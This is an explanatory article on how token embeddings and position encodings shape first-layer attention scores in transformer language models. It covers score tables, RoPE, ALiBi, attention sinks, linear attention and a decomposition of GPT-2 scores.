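# How far token embeddings determine early-layer attention in transformer language models

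## What the first attention layer receives and computes

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights. The layers work on one vector per token, and the attention step in each layer carries information from one token's vector to another's. How much information passes between any two tokens depends on attention weights, which the model computes anew for every text.

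Researchers often start explaining a model's behaviour from its attention weights, since these are easy to plot and seem to show which words the model connects. In the first layer, the weights can depend only on the token embeddings and the order of the tokens, because no information has yet passed between tokens. The question is how much this explains about the weights, and whether a similar explanation holds a few layers later.

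### From text to vectors

Take the sentence "Then the cat saw the dog" and treat each word as one token. A tokenizer, the program that cuts up text, turns each word into an index into a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses the index to pick out one row of a learned matrix $E$. That row is the token embedding. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, counting from 1, the vector that enters the first layer is

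$$x_i = E[t_i]$$

Some models add a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer. Without that vector, "the" at position 2 and "the" at position 5 enter the layer as the same list of numbers.

The vector $x_i$ is also the starting state of the residual stream, a vector kept for each position, to which every layer adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Within a layer, the attention heads usually add their outputs first, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately, adds its own. Attention is therefore the only component that takes input from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

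A layer is one attention-plus-MLP block, and the first layer is the block directly above the embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin number layers from 1, but most code and many papers number them from 0, so "layer 1" in a paper may well mean the second layer. Similarly, "position zero" usually means the first token.

### One head, step by step

A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices. Before the heads do anything, the model normalises the running vector, which keeps its entries in a manageable range:

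$$n_i = \gamma \odot \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \beta$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x_i$, the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same at every position, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Despite its name, this operation, LayerNorm, works on each token's vector separately, so it carries nothing from one token to the next. Many newer models, such as the one described by the formulas in *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026), use RMSNorm, which also works on one vector at a time but skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

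Each head then multiplies the normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q n_i, \qquad k_i = W_K n_i, \qquad v_i = W_V n_i$$

The query is the vector that a position uses to gather information, and the key is what other positions' queries match against. The value is what a position passes on when another position attends to it. The match between position $i$'s query and position $j$'s key gives the attention score:

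$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the original transformer. Dot products of long vectors can get very large, which causes numerical trouble and weakens the training signal. The division counteracts this.

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. The causal mask therefore rules out every later position:

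$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j > i$$

At "cat", the head can draw on "Then", "the" and "cat" itself, and never on "saw". The softmax function turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

All the weights from one position are positive and sum to 1. Suppose that at "cat" the scores for "Then", "the" and "cat" are 0, 1 and 2. The weights come out at about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Now swap "Then" for some other word whose score is 3. The score for "the" is still 1, but its weight drops from 0.24 to 0.09, because the newcomer takes a larger share. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is general.)

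Last, the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the length of the running vector:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

This is the attention output, which the model adds to $x_i$ along with the outputs of the other heads. Elhage and colleagues stress that the computation splits into two parts, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determining where information comes from and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determining what information moves, given the attention weights.

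### Why context cannot reach a first-layer query

Putting the steps together, a first-layer query is

$$q_i = W_Q \, \mathrm{norm}(E[t_i])$$

After training, only the token $t_i$ can vary on the right-hand side. Jurafsky and Martin give an example sentence about trees along a bank, in which the earlier word "pond" shows that the bank is the edge of some water. In the first layer, "bank" has the same query, key and value in that sentence as in one about a mortgage. The head can still attend from "bank" to "pond", and the layer's output would then differ between the two sentences.

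Graef (2024) observes in *Transformer tricks* that, for many models, the first layer's queries, keys and values can be computed once for each token in the vocabulary, stored in a table, and looked up from then on. The table replaces the computation exactly, which is possible only because the surrounding text does not affect them. For Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the table cuts the first layer's memory reads at each step from about 25 million numbers to 10,240 for a single sequence, while total memory grows by 2%. The trick works only for the first layer, so the overall saving for a 32-layer model is at most 3%.

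The second layer applies the same kinds of matrices to running vectors that already include information the first layer's heads added from earlier positions. A second-layer query for "bank" can therefore depend on whether "pond" appeared earlier, so it can't be stored in a table with one row per token.

### Where position enters

Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on word order. A first-layer head would give the same output at "cat" for "Then the cat" as for "the Then cat". Models add information about word order in several ways, and the relevant difference here is which step each one alters.

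GPT-2 alters the input. It has a learned position embedding $P[i]$ for every absolute position and adds it to the token embedding before the first layer:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + P[i]$$

The original transformer did the same with fixed vectors made from sines and cosines. Because the vectors are added before the query, key and value are computed, all three depend on position. Graef notes that this rules out the lookup table, which would need a row for every combination of token and position.

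RoPE (rotary position embedding), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), leaves the input alone and acts on queries and keys. It rotates each of them by angles that grow with position, so that the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

with $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$. If both tokens move along by the same number of places, both vectors turn by the same extra angle and their dot product stays as it was. EleutherAI's explanation of *rotary embeddings* derives the method from this requirement: the score should depend on the two vectors and the distance between them, and on nothing else about position. Values get no rotation. In a RoPE model, then, two copies of a token have identical first-layer values wherever they stand, which is not so in GPT-2. The lookup table also survives, since the rotation can come after the lookup.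 Most recent models with downloadable weights use RoPE, according to Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) acts later still, on the score. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope $m$ is a constant that differs between heads. In ALiBi models with eight heads, it ranges from 1/2 to 1/256, so the score of a token ten places back drops by 5 in the head with the steepest slope and by about 0.04 in the head with the shallowest. RoPE and ALiBi both apply in every layer, whereas GPT-2 adds its position vectors only once, before the first layer.

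A model can also omit positional encoding. A given first-layer query then assigns a key the same score regardless of the key's position, and token order matters only through the attention mask, which determines which tokens each position can attend to.

### The first position

The causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so $a_{11} = 1$ in every head of every layer, regardless of the token's embedding. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, with its own learned embedding, in this position. Of the five models that Kiya and colleagues tested, the tokenizers for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B add a BOS token, while those for Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B do not.

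The first position is also the usual site of an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. Kiya and colleagues count a head as having a sink at a position if the average weight that position receives from itself and all later positions exceeds 0.3. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, repeats the finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. The survey links sinks to the softmax, which makes weights sum to 1, so even a head with no relevant token in reach must put its weight somewhere. A BOS token strengthens the effect in some models but is not necessary, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports first-position sinks in models without one. The sink counts above combine heads from all layers, so they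 do not show what first-layer heads do.

### Four meanings of "determined by the embeddings"

The tokens and their order trivially determine attention in every layer, because the model has no other input. The claim that token embeddings determine early-layer attention is informative only if it specifies which tokens matter and for which quantity. There are four candidate versions of the claim, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

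In the first layer, token embeddings determine the queries and keys by construction, because each is computed from a single token's embedding, together with that token's position if the model adds a position vector or rotates the queries and keys.

Each attention score in the first layer depends on two tokens. If position had no effect, a head's scores would form a fixed table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With RoPE or ALiBi, the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, and with learned position embeddings it also depends on their absolute positions. How much position changes the scores in a trained model is an empirical question.

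The attention weight between two tokens depends on every token up to the current position, not just on the embeddings of those two. Replacing "Then" with another word changed the weight on "the" without changing its score. At the first position, the weight is 1 regardless of the embedding.

The last of the four quantities, the attention output, depends on the values as well as the weights. It is a weighted average of the value vectors, so if all the values a token can attend to are equal, the output is the same whatever the weights are.

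## Attention scores as a table over pairs of tokens

If position does not affect attention scores, a first-layer head has one fixed score for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote all these scores as a single matrix. Researchers can use it to see which pairs a head scores highly without running the model on any text, though the matrix alone does not give the attention weights.

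### From the score formula to the table

Put the formulas for the query and the key into the score, and the two weight matrices end up side by side:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q n_i) \cdot (W_K n_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{n_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, n_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects the score, and Elhage and colleagues call it $W_{QK}$. In the first layer, the normalised vector $n_i$ has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens. Line these vectors up as the columns of a matrix $W_E$, and one multiplication gives every score that the head can produce:

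$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \, W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score with token $a$ as the query and token $b$ as the key. Swapping the two tokens generally gives a different number. $W_E$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix $E$, with normalisation already applied to each token's vector. Normalising in advance like this works only in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues leave out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$. Adding bias vectors to the queries and keys changes the entries, but there is still one per pair.

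With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and each head has its own table. Each entry is the dot product of a query and a key, which have 64 numbers each in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. In those models, the whole table is the product of a 50,000-by-64 matrix of queries and a 64-by-50,000 matrix of keys. It therefore has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 rows. The two matrices contain 6.4 million numbers in total, so training cannot set the 2.5 billion scores independently. Changing one token's key generally shifts that token's score with nearly every possible query.

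A low-rank table can still give each token a distinct best match. For example, a head can give every token its highest score with itself using only two numbers per token, if the 50,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle and each token's point serves as both its query and its key. But a token's neighbours on the circle score within one part in a hundred million of the top, so the vectors would have to be enormous for the softmax to separate them. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) describes a single head that finds the matching entry for any key using embeddings of four numbers. The construction needs more digits of precision as the vocabulary grows, and it assumes that all the attention goes to the highest score, which softmax only approximates.

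RoPE multiplies the number of tables. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and turns every pair at its own frequency, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines it. Since only the distance between the two tokens matters, a single rotation of the key can replace the separate rotations of query and key. For a key that stands $\Delta$ places before the query, the table becomes

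$$S_\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \, W_E^\top W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K W_E$$

Each head has one such table for each distance, so it has 4,096 tables for a text of 4,096 tokens. All of them come from the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and each has rank at most $d_k$. At distance zero, a token can only be paired with itself, so only the diagonal of that table is used.

Nobody needs to write these tables out, because the queries and keys contain the same information in far less space. Graef's proposed lookup table stores the queries and keys for each token. For Mistral-7B, it holds 10,240 numbers per token: 4,096 for the embedding, 4,096 for the queries of all 32 heads, and 1,024 each for the keys and the values. Writing out the scores for every pair of tokens, even at a single distance, would take about 33 billion entries, more than four times the number of weights in the model.

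Graef's method can precompute more in models such as Pythia-6.9B, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. The first MLP's output then also depends on only one token and can be stored in the table. For a single sequence, this reduces the numbers the first layer reads per step from about 185 million to 16,384. In models such as Mistral, where the MLP comes after attention, the MLP's input includes information from other tokens, so only the queries, keys and values can be precomputed.

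The idea is older than transformer language models. *Sharp Models on Dull Hardware* (2017) describes a translation system that stored first-hidden-layer vectors for each word. Storing vectors for only the 8,000 most frequent words cut the extra memory by 90% and still covered more than 95% of the words in running text.

### What trained tables contain

The score table shows which tokens a head favours, but not what the head does with them, so Elhage and colleagues built a second table of the same size, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final running vector into a score for every possible next token. Each entry in this table gives how much the head would raise or lower the score of one possible next token if it put all its attention on a given token.

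"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reads the two tables together in models with one attention layer and no MLP. Each head's behaviour then breaks down into triples of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. The paper calls these skip-trigrams because any number of other tokens can stand between the first two. In one of them, "Israel" followed some way later by "K" makes "nes" more likely as the next token, as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

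By a test based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy, meaning that they raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Their score tables give higher scores to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads can also copy a name that is tokenized differently the second time. For example, the tokenizer may have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front but split the name into "R" and "alph" without one. These heads attend from "R" back to the complete name and raise the probability of "alph".

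The same reading exposes an error built into the design. The first table links the earlier token to the current one, and the second table links the earlier token to the next one. No table covers all three, so a head's effect has roughly the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) \, f_2(a, c)$$

with $a$ for the earlier token, $b$ for the current one and $c$ for the next. Suppose that a single head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To do so it must attend to "keep" from "in" as well as from "at", and "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The head then also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models, and they think the trade is probably a good one for the model on balance. Other heads can offset part of the error. How much it costs in prediction quality, they leave as an open question.

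### The same scores, different weights

The score table alone does not give the attention weights, because the softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of the exponentiated scores for all tokens the query can attend to. As an invented example, suppose a head ignores position and the query is "iens", as in the word "sapiens". Its exponentiated scores are 20 for "_sap" (the underscore stands for a space), 1 for "the" and 2 for "iens" itself.

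| Attended token | Weight in "the _sap iens" | Weight in "_sap the _sap iens" |
|---|---|---|
| earlier "_sap" | absent | 20/43 = 0.47 |
| "the" | 1/23 = 0.04 | 1/43 = 0.02 |
| later "_sap" | 20/23 = 0.87 | 20/43 = 0.47 |
| "iens" | 2/23 = 0.09 | 2/43 = 0.05 |

Adding a second "_sap" nearly halves the weight on the first, though no score has changed. The two copies together get 0.93, slightly more than the single copy had. With ten copies, each would get just under 0.10, and all ten together would get 0.985. Someone looking only at a plot of the weights might conclude that the head links "iens" to "_sap" more weakly in the longer text, even though the table entry is the same.

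Scores also can't be compared across rows. Adding 5 to every entry in the row for "iens" multiplies all its exponentiated scores by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. So an entry of 3 can be the highest score in one row and negligible in another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and see no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

Because tokens compete for attention, a head can do more than a list of skip-trigrams would suggest. For example, a head that copies names might give some other token a far higher score than any name, and that token's value might be close to zero. Whenever the token appears, it receives nearly all the attention weight and the copying stops, whereas a skip-trigram with a fixed effect would still raise the name's logit. Predicting the head's output therefore requires knowing which tokens occur together in a text, information that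 the model's weights do not contain.

### What a single-token key leaves out

The table has one column for each token, so "_sap", like "bank", has the same key wherever it appears, apart from any effect of position. A first-layer head that helps complete "sapiens" will therefore score "_sap" just as highly in a text about maple syrup, if "iens" appears later in that text.

The key also contains nothing about the neighbouring token. Suppose a text lists "colour red size large" and then asks for the size. To answer, a head must find the token that follows "size", but in the first layer "large" has the same key after "size" as after "colour". The head could attend to "size" instead, but the value there contains information only about "size", not about "large". *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* proves that, with limited numerical precision, compact one-layer models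 cannot solve this task in general, and attempts to train one-layer models on it also failed. A two-layer construction succeeds with embeddings of seven numbers because the first layer can move information between neighbours before the second layer forms its keys.

A third thing missing from the key is whether the token occurs more than once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a task that depends on this. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of the two names again, and a middle marker. The model must give the name that occurred only once, which is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John". With six names there are 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models had no MLP and no normalisation, and their running vectors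 had eight entries.

The model with one layer and one head failed. It gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, and from the middle marker it attended about equally to both. If the head treats all six names alike, it cannot do better, because attention weights are never negative. If attending to a name makes that name more likely, the extra mention can only favor the repeated name, and no division of the weights among the three name slots makes the single name more likely than the repeated one in both kinds of sequence. If attending to a name makes it less likely, the four names absent from the sequence get the highest probabilities.

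Adding a second head brought accuracy to 100%. One head still copies the two names at the start. The other puts about half its attention weight on the third position, where the repeated name always appears, and its output points roughly along the difference between the right name and the wrong one. When the two outputs are added, the wrong name largely cancels out.

Adhikari also reports that the second head's attention to the first two names changes with the type of sequence and is higher for the name that is not repeated. The formula for first-layer scores rules out the explanation that the head detects repetition. From the middle marker, the scores for "John" in the first slot and "Mary" in the second are the same in "John Mary Mary" as in "John Mary John", so the ratio between the two attention weights cannot change when only the third name does. The reported shift must come from comparing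 or averaging sequences with different names, some of which have higher scores than others.

Much of the success depends on position. The repeat always comes third, so a head can find it by position without comparing names. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70%. All these figures come from the models' training sequences, and they are better evidence of what one layer can represent than of what a language model would learn from ordinary text.

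### What training puts into the table

The formulas don't determine which pairs of tokens get high scores. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives which pairs do early in training. Its model has attention layers without MLPs and adds a learned term to each score based on the distance between the tokens. The model has no embedding matrix. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, so the query-key matrix is itself a table over token pairs, without the limit on rank. The paper works out the largest term in the training updates when the weights start close to zero.

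The result depends on three statistics of the training text. The bigram mapping records how often one token directly follows another. The interchangeability mapping records how similar the tokens that precede one word are to those that precede another, and this similarity is high for "she" and "he". The context mapping records how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish".

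Training combines these into the attention table in a way that resembles assigning credit. Suppose "pond" appears early in a story and "the fish" comes later. "Pond" gets credit as a predictor of "fish", based on how often it precedes "fish" and words interchangeable with "fish". The credit then goes to "the", the token from which the model has to predict "fish", so the entry with "the" as the query and "pond" as the key grows. Over a whole corpus, an entry ends up large if the key token helps to predict what usually follows the query token. This fits the copying heads of Elhage and colleagues, which attend to tokens that could plausibly come next.

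The derivation also shows the order in which the model learns its weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the weights that produce the predictions have grown roughly in proportion to $s\eta$, the value weights to $(s\eta)^2$, and the attention table to $(s\eta)^4$. Since $s\eta$ is small at this stage, the attention scores are the last to move away from zero.

Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. With these settings and the lower of their learning rates, the theorem's condition covers only about five steps of training. But over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned attention weights never fell below 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity stayed above 0.7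 for all the weights, even after the model's loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35.

They then tested the theory on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with checkpoints saved throughout its training. They ran each token through the model alone, averaged the query-key products over the heads of each layer, and compared the resulting table with the theory. Early in training, the match was strong in every layer except the first, which is the only layer where a token-pair table is exact. The theory might still hold for single heads in that layer, but they checked individual heads only in layers 2, 13 and 24, counting from 1. As training continued, the weights drifted away from the predicted statistics, beginning with the earlier layers.

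### Designs that break the table

The table exists only if each first-layer query and key is computed from a single token and the head scores them by a dot product. Both conditions hold in models such as LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, but not in some large open models from 2026.

Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes the short convolutions in Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters from Thinking Machines Lab. These convolutions combine the vector at each position with the vectors at the positions just before it. According to the deployment guide from vLLM, a program for running large models, every layer applies them to the keys, values, attention output and MLP output, with a window of four positions. The guide lists none for the queries, so a first-layer query still depends on one token, while a key depends on up to four.

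A complete score table would now need a column for every run of four tokens. If the convolution is a plain weighted sum, however, the score splits into familiar parts:

$$q_i \cdot \sum_{m=0}^{3} c_m \odot k_{j-m} = \sum_{m=0}^{3} q_i \cdot (c_m \odot k_{j-m})$$

Here $c_m$ is the learned weight vector for the token $m$ places back. Each term on the right is an entry in an ordinary token-pair table, so four tables replace one. This also removes the obstacle in the "size large" example, since the key at "large" now includes a contribution from "size". N-gram embeddings, which a model looks up for a whole run of tokens, would also make the query depend on several tokens. They would not necessarily split into a sum like this, because each run can have a vector unrelated to those of its parts.

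Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has no softmax attention in its first layer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, the model's configuration has full attention in every fourth layer from 4 to 92 and in layer 93, the last. The other 69 layers, including the first three, use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes the same repeating block of three linear layers and one full-attention layer. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the November successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 linear layers.

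A linear layer of this type does not keep the earlier keys and values. It has a memory of fixed size, which it updates at every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model that uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four layers, describes the update in plain terms. The layer retrieves the value that the memory holds for the new token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference, while older content decays. With $M_i$ for the memory after token $i$, the equations in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) amount to

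$$M_i = M_{i-1} D_i + \beta_i \, (v_i - M_{i-1} D_i k_i) \, k_i^\top$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_i$ contains the decay factors for token $i$ and the number $\beta_i$ sets how strongly the layer writes. Multiplying the memory by a query retrieves a mixture of earlier values. Working backwards through the updates gives the coefficient of each value $v_j$ in that mixture:

$$c_{ij} = \beta_j \, k_j^\top \left( \prod_{m=j+1}^{i} D_m \, (I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top) \right) q_i$$

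This coefficient acts as an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the coefficients at a position need not sum to 1. The product in the middle has a factor for every token after $j$, up to and including token $i$. Replacing a word between "_sap" and "iens" therefore changes the coefficient in a way that depends on the replacement's key and decay factors. In a softmax head, the pair's score would stay the same, and the new word could change the weight only through the sum in the denominator.

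The softmax head counted a second "_sap" in full, whereas the linear layer writes only what the memory does not already hold for that key. The embeddings and the order of the tokens still determine every coefficient in Kimi K3's first layer, but a table of token pairs cannot contain these coefficients, even with a separate table for each distance.

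## How position shares control of the scores

In GPT-2's first layer, an attention head's score for a pair of tokens varies with their positions, because the model adds a position vector to each token embedding. For GPT-2 small, researchers have separated these scores into parts that come from the tokens, from their positions, and from both together.

### Expanding the score

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) derive the expansion to study how early layers put split words such as "sapiens" back together. The input to the first layer is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is the token embedding $E[t_i]$ and $p_i$ is the position vector $P[i]$.

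LayerNorm comes first. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, and $\beta$ is a constant vector, so all three can move into the query's weights and bias. Only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ has to stay outside:

$$q_i = W_Q n_i + b_Q = \tilde W_Q \frac{x_i}{\sigma_i} + \tilde b_Q$$

Here $\tilde W_Q = W_Q \, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) \, (I - \tfrac{1}{d} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$ and $\tilde b_Q = W_Q \beta + b_Q$, with $d$ for the number of entries in $x_i$. The key has the same form, and the score becomes

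$$\sqrt{d_k} \, s_{ij} = q_i \cdot \tilde W_K \frac{x_j}{\sigma_j} + q_i \cdot \tilde b_K$$

The last term contains the key bias but nothing about position $j$. It therefore adds the same number to every score from position $i$, and a number added to a whole row of scores cancels in the softmax. So the key bias has no effect on the attention weights, and the same argument holds in every later layer of GPT-2. The query bias is different, because it meets a different key at each position. Dropping the key-bias term and writing out the query gives

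$$\sqrt{d_k} \, s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top A \, x_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{u^\top x_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad A = \tilde W_Q^\top \tilde W_K, \quad u = \tilde W_K^\top \tilde b_Q$$

Replacing each $x$ with $e + p$ splits the first fraction into four terms and the second into two.

| Term | Numerator | Divisor | What the numerator depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{ee}$ | $e_i^\top A \, e_j$ | $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current token and attended token |
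| $T^{pp}$ | $p_i^\top A \, p_j$ | $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current position and attended position |
| $T^{ep}$ | $e_i^\top A \, p_j$ | $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current token and attended position |
| $T^{pe}$ | $p_i^\top A \, e_j$ | $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ | current position and attended token |
| $T^{e}$ | $u^\top e_j$ | $\sigma_j$ | attended token only |
| $T^{p}$ | $u^\top p_j$ | $\sigma_j$ | attended position only |

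$T^{ee}$ is the token affinity. If it were the only term, and its divisor did not involve position, each head would again have a single table of scores for token pairs. $T^e$ and $T^p$ exist only because the query has a constant part. Kamoda and colleagues point out that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in their linear layers, so these two terms have no direct counterpart in those models.

### Why the split is not fully clean

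The numerators separate tokens from positions, but the divisors do not. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the sum $e_j + p_j$, whose square is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \mathrm{Var}(e_j) + \mathrm{Var}(p_j) + 2 \, \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, p_j)$$

where the variances and the covariance run over the entries of the vectors. Moving "_sap" to another position can therefore change its token affinity with "iens", and the value of $T^p$ at position 200 depends on which word stands there.

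In GPT-2 small the effect of position on the divisor turns out to be slight. Kamoda and colleagues found nearly the same variance in almost all the position vectors, and the covariance is on average 46 times smaller than the variance of the token embeddings. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, makes the same point with lengths and angles. After the first 100 positions or so, the position vectors vary only moderately in length. They are also almost at right angles to the token embeddings: the largest cosine similarity is 0.15, and it belongs to a glitch token, an oddity of the vocabulary. By Pythagoras, then,

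$$|e_j + p_j| \approx \sqrt{|e_j|^2 + C^2}$$

with a constant $C$ in place of the length of the position vector. The right-hand side depends on the token alone. (Once the mean is gone, the length of a vector is just $\sqrt{d}$ times its standard deviation, so the two accounts agree.)

Gibson suggests that stable vector lengths help the model by keeping token and position information separate. The measurements fit this idea, but they don't show that training produced such vectors for this reason.

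The token itself still affects the divisor. Rare tokens tend to have embeddings with larger variance. In Kamoda and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between frequency and variance is −0.63. A rare token therefore tends to have a larger divisor, which brings the position terms at that token closer to zero.

### A rising term and a wave

The number that $T^p$ assigns to a position does not depend on where the current token is, except through the divisor. In the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss in detail, heads 1 and 7 of the 12 (counting from 0), this number rises steadily from near the start of the text to near the end. Because the causal mask removes everything after the current token, the highest value still available is always close to that token, so the term favours nearby positions.

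If the rise were a perfectly straight line, $T^p$ would be the same thing as ALiBi. With a slope $\alpha$,

$$\alpha j = \alpha i - \alpha \, (i - j)$$

and the softmax cancels $\alpha i$, which is the same for every attended position. What is left is a penalty in proportion to distance. GPT-2 has learned something close to this penalty from data, although its designers built in no preference for near tokens.

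$T^{pp}$ compares the two positions and rises and falls in waves as the attended position moves back through the text. It too is high for nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues added $T^p$ and $T^{pp}$ for a current token about 500 places into the text and applied the softmax to the sum. The weight became concentrated on the nearest tokens, and the waves almost disappeared, because the exponential in the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. In head 1, for example, $T^{pp}$ covers a range of about 40 over most of the text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$ reduces a gap of 40 to 5, which makes one weight about 150 times the other. A distant crest well below the nearby scores therefore gets almost no weight.

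They then compared this prediction with the average attention weights on real web text. Head 7 largely matched it, with most of the weight on the nearest tokens. Head 1 instead attended mainly to the current token, because its token affinity, which peaks for identical tokens, covers a far wider range than its position terms. Comparing averages is a fairly lenient test, since averaging over many texts smooths out the effects of particular words. The position terms may describe the average well but miss the pattern in any one sentence.

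### Removing one term at a time

A term can be numerically large and still do nothing, as the key bias shows. Kamoda and colleagues therefore measured importance by removal. They subtracted one term from all the scores of a head, applied the softmax again, and compared the new weights $a'$ with the original weights $a$ by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

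$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a' \,\|\, a) = \sum_{j \le i} a'_{ij} \ln \frac{a'_{ij}}{a_{ij}}$$

The result is zero if the pattern stays the same, as it does when a term adds the same number to every score, however large that number is.

The token affinity $T^{ee}$, the two position terms $T^p$ and $T^{pp}$, and the token bias $T^e$ all made a large difference in heads 1 and 7. The two mixed terms, $T^{ep}$ and $T^{pe}$, mattered less. So in these heads, the current word only slightly affects which positions get high scores, and its position only slightly affects which words do.

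The test measures a term's importance given all the other terms, so the result depends on more than the term's size. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and one term lowers the score of token X by 2. If the two tokens have equal weights, removing the term changes the weights to 0.88 for X and 0.12 for the other, and the divergence is 0.33. If the other token leads by 10, removing the term reduces its lead to 8, and the divergence is only 0.0004. In a head with a very strong token affinity, a position term may therefore look unimportant on texts where one word receives almost all the attention, yet still determine how attention is split between two copies of that word.

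### The first and last position vectors

Two position vectors do not follow the pattern of constant variance. Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance is exceptionally high at the first position and very low at position 1,024, the last that GPT-2 accepts.

The high variance at the first position makes $\sigma_1$ large, so dividing by it shrinks every term for that position towards zero. The position part of the score is negative there before the division, so shrinking it raises the score. With invented numbers, if the divisor is 0.5 at the first position and 0.2 elsewhere, a numerator of −4 gives −8 at the first position and −20 elsewhere, a difference of 12 points. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule in LayerNorm that raises the weight of the attended position if it is the first.

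They propose that the rule makes the first token available as an attention sink. In the first layer, this would mostly matter early in a text, because $T^p$ keeps rising with position and the scores of nearby tokens eventually overtake the first token's. About 500 tokens in, the position terms of head 7 no longer give the first token a noticeable share of attention. They base the proposal on reading the weights and do not test it by changing the variance and measuring the effect on the sink.

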